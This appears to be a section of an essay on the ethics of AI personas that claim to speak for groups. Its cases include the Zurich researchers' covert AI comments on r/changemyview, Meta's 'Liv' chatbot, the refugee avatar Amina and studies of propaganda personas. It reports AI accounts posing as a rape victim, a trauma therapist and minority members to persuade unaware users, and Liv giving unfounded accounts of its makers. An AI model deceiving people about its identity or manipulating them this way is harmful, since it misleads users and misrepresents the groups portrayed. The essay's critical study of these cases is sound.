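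The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to stop publication of the paper. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but refused to block the paper, saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

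The university's tone changed after Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had originally advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The spokesperson said the committee would be stricter in future and would consult online communities before experiments. The researchers first defended the study, then apologised and decided not to publish it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. It is therefore unclear what authority the formal warning had.

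### Speaking for a group without asking it

Refugees in Metche did not choose Amina's words, and Black mothers did not agree to have Liv speak as one of them. Critics object that such personas take a group's voice without its consent. The harm does not depend on inaccuracy, since people can resent even an accurate impersonation.

The best reply to the objection about consent is that a group cannot consent as a body, and that writers have always created characters from groups other than their own. A strict consent rule would forbid many novels, as well as television dramas like *Six Feet Under*, whose gay characters may have reduced some viewers' prejudice. This is a good argument against requiring everyone's permission, but it does not excuse leaving group members out altogether. Critics can read a whole novel, whereas they could never see most of the AI persona Liv's conversations with users.

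Consent is easier to obtain when a persona has identifiable sources, such as the three Chinese students behind GroupEnvoy, who knew what they were contributing to. For a persona of a whole population, Albrecht's proposal to give community organisations binding authority goes further than the usual consultation, but someone has to decide which organisations speak for the community. The proposal also fits Abdalla badly, because few people would want the RSF to approve its own portrayal, and it would presumably choose a flattering one. For an armed group, checking the persona against the group's documented conduct makes more sense, and Albrecht recommends this too.

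### People able to speak for themselves

Workshop participants also feared that aid officials would listen to Amina instead of refugees. Getting refugees' consent would not resolve this concern, because even an avatar they had designed and approved could take up time, money or attention that would otherwise have gone to them.

Albrecht responds that when fighting or an outbreak of disease makes a survey impossible, an avatar's answers may be better than none. Ordinary surveys also have faults, since untrained interpreters distort replies and refugees may tell an official who controls food aid what they think will help their families.

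This is a reasonable defence of a persona as a last resort, but Amina is a weak example. Albrecht could check her answers only because organisations had already put the questions to real refugees, and an aid worker could read those surveys instead. Where no survey exists, nobody can check the answers, and older documents may not cover what people need after a new outbreak. The case for Abdalla is stronger. Negotiators can't rehearse with an actual commander, so the avatar replaces a colleague playing the part rather than the commander.

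Whether simulated contact displaces real contact depends on what users would otherwise have done. A partisan who would never talk to the other side loses no real contact by talking to a chatbot. But if a school cancels a refugee's visit because Amina is cheaper, the pupils do lose real contact, and they may not notice the difference.

### Deception and its defence

Members of r/changemyview did not know that they were talking to machines or taking part in research. The researchers said that telling them would have made the study impossible. In a comment quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they argued that malicious actors could already use the same methods to manipulate elections or incite hatred, so it was better to measure the danger first in a controlled, low-risk study.

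Research ethics allows some studies without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that such studies should usually pose no greater risk than daily life, address a question no other method can answer, and produce knowledge that justifies the exception. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A study inside a community needs permission from those who look after it, as a study in a school needs the school's permission. Hurst thinks that the moderators had that role, and that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the experiment was not low-risk.

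It is harder to say whether another method would have worked. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers did. Neither study involved posing as a rape victim on a public forum. The Zurich researchers could answer that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. That supports running a field experiment, but the moderators say they gladly work with researchers who ask first.

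### What a label fixes

Telling users that they are talking to an AI keeps them from mistaking its stories for real testimony. Readers who know that the assault described in a comment was invented can judge the comment's argument without the story. Disclosure also need not prevent contact from working. The revised Republican chatbot used by Lira Luttges and colleagues told users it was a bot and still made Democrats warmer towards Republicans on the day of the conversation. Anyone running a contact programme therefore has little reason to hide the use of AI.

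However, people have to notice the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment with a short text about nutrition. Only about 42 per cent of those who read the version labelled as AI-written reported that it had mentioned a source. Even on services built around AI characters, some users are unsure whether they are talking to a person. In one Reddit thread collected in *RealityTest* (2026), a user asks whether real people are answering on Character.AI.

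EDGE Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'* reports that Liv's profile and a pinned post both described it as an AI managed by Meta, alongside generated pictures of a girl in a ballet costume and a trip to an ice rink. The label did not address the objection that a company was performing a Black woman's life, and the people who raised it were not asking for a clearer label. The workshop participants also already knew that Amina was artificial.

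A label also gives no information about who built a persona or what material it draws on. Albrecht wants users to be able to ask the system in ordinary conversation which sources it used for an answer. Relying on its replies is risky because a persona can give a fluent but unfounded account of itself, as Liv's replies about its makers show. A written record, published by the developer and open to members of the portrayed group, would be easier to trust. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise argue that disclosure rules are not enough and that auditors should examine how AI systems establish their credibility.

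### Personas made to confirm a stereotype

Disclosure rules are least effective against people who intend to deceive. A propagandist could give a minority persona the opinions or manners that a hostile audience already expects, so that readers think a member of the group has confirmed them. The Zurich accounts sometimes came close to this, apparently unintentionally. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one wrote as a Black man and described being Black as an ideal subject for playing the victim. Another, quoted by Willison, claimed to have a Hispanic wife whose immigrant relatives nearly all wanted tight immigration control. Both comments had passed a researcher's check for harmful content.

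An AI persona of a refugee or minority member can do more damage than an openly hostile outsider, because readers may attribute the outsider's remarks to prejudice. The broad review of media portrayals is consistent with this, since only the outgroup's own evaluations were related to majority attitudes. A persona can also be unpleasant to any number of people at once.

Such personas don't require the most advanced models. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) gave small models eight personas, each with a set ideology and tone, and tested how well they stayed in character when replying to 180 old threads from r/changemyview. It did not measure how the replies affected readers. The Zurich experiment measured deltas, which record that someone found an argument persuasive, but not how readers felt afterwards about Black people or immigrants.

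Williams-Ceci and colleagues' 2025 experiments on a sexist stereotype and Hruschka and Appel's 2026 test of a firm chatbot come closer to measuring harm. The firm chatbot made people colder towards their opponents even though it belonged to no group, so a rude chatbot that claimed to speak for those opponents might do more harm.

The size of the danger also depends on whether people meet such personas in passing or in long conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. Eight weeks of covert argument on an economic policy moved opinion by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Their chatbot did not use outgroup personas, so the study did not measure how much such a persona would add to the effect.

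Researchers could test that without deceiving forum users. Volunteers could read the same hostile comment attributed to a group member, an outsider or a labelled AI, rate the group, and then immediately learn that the comment was invented. If the comment lowered ratings as much when attributed to a labelled AI as when attributed to a group member, a label would do very little to protect the group.
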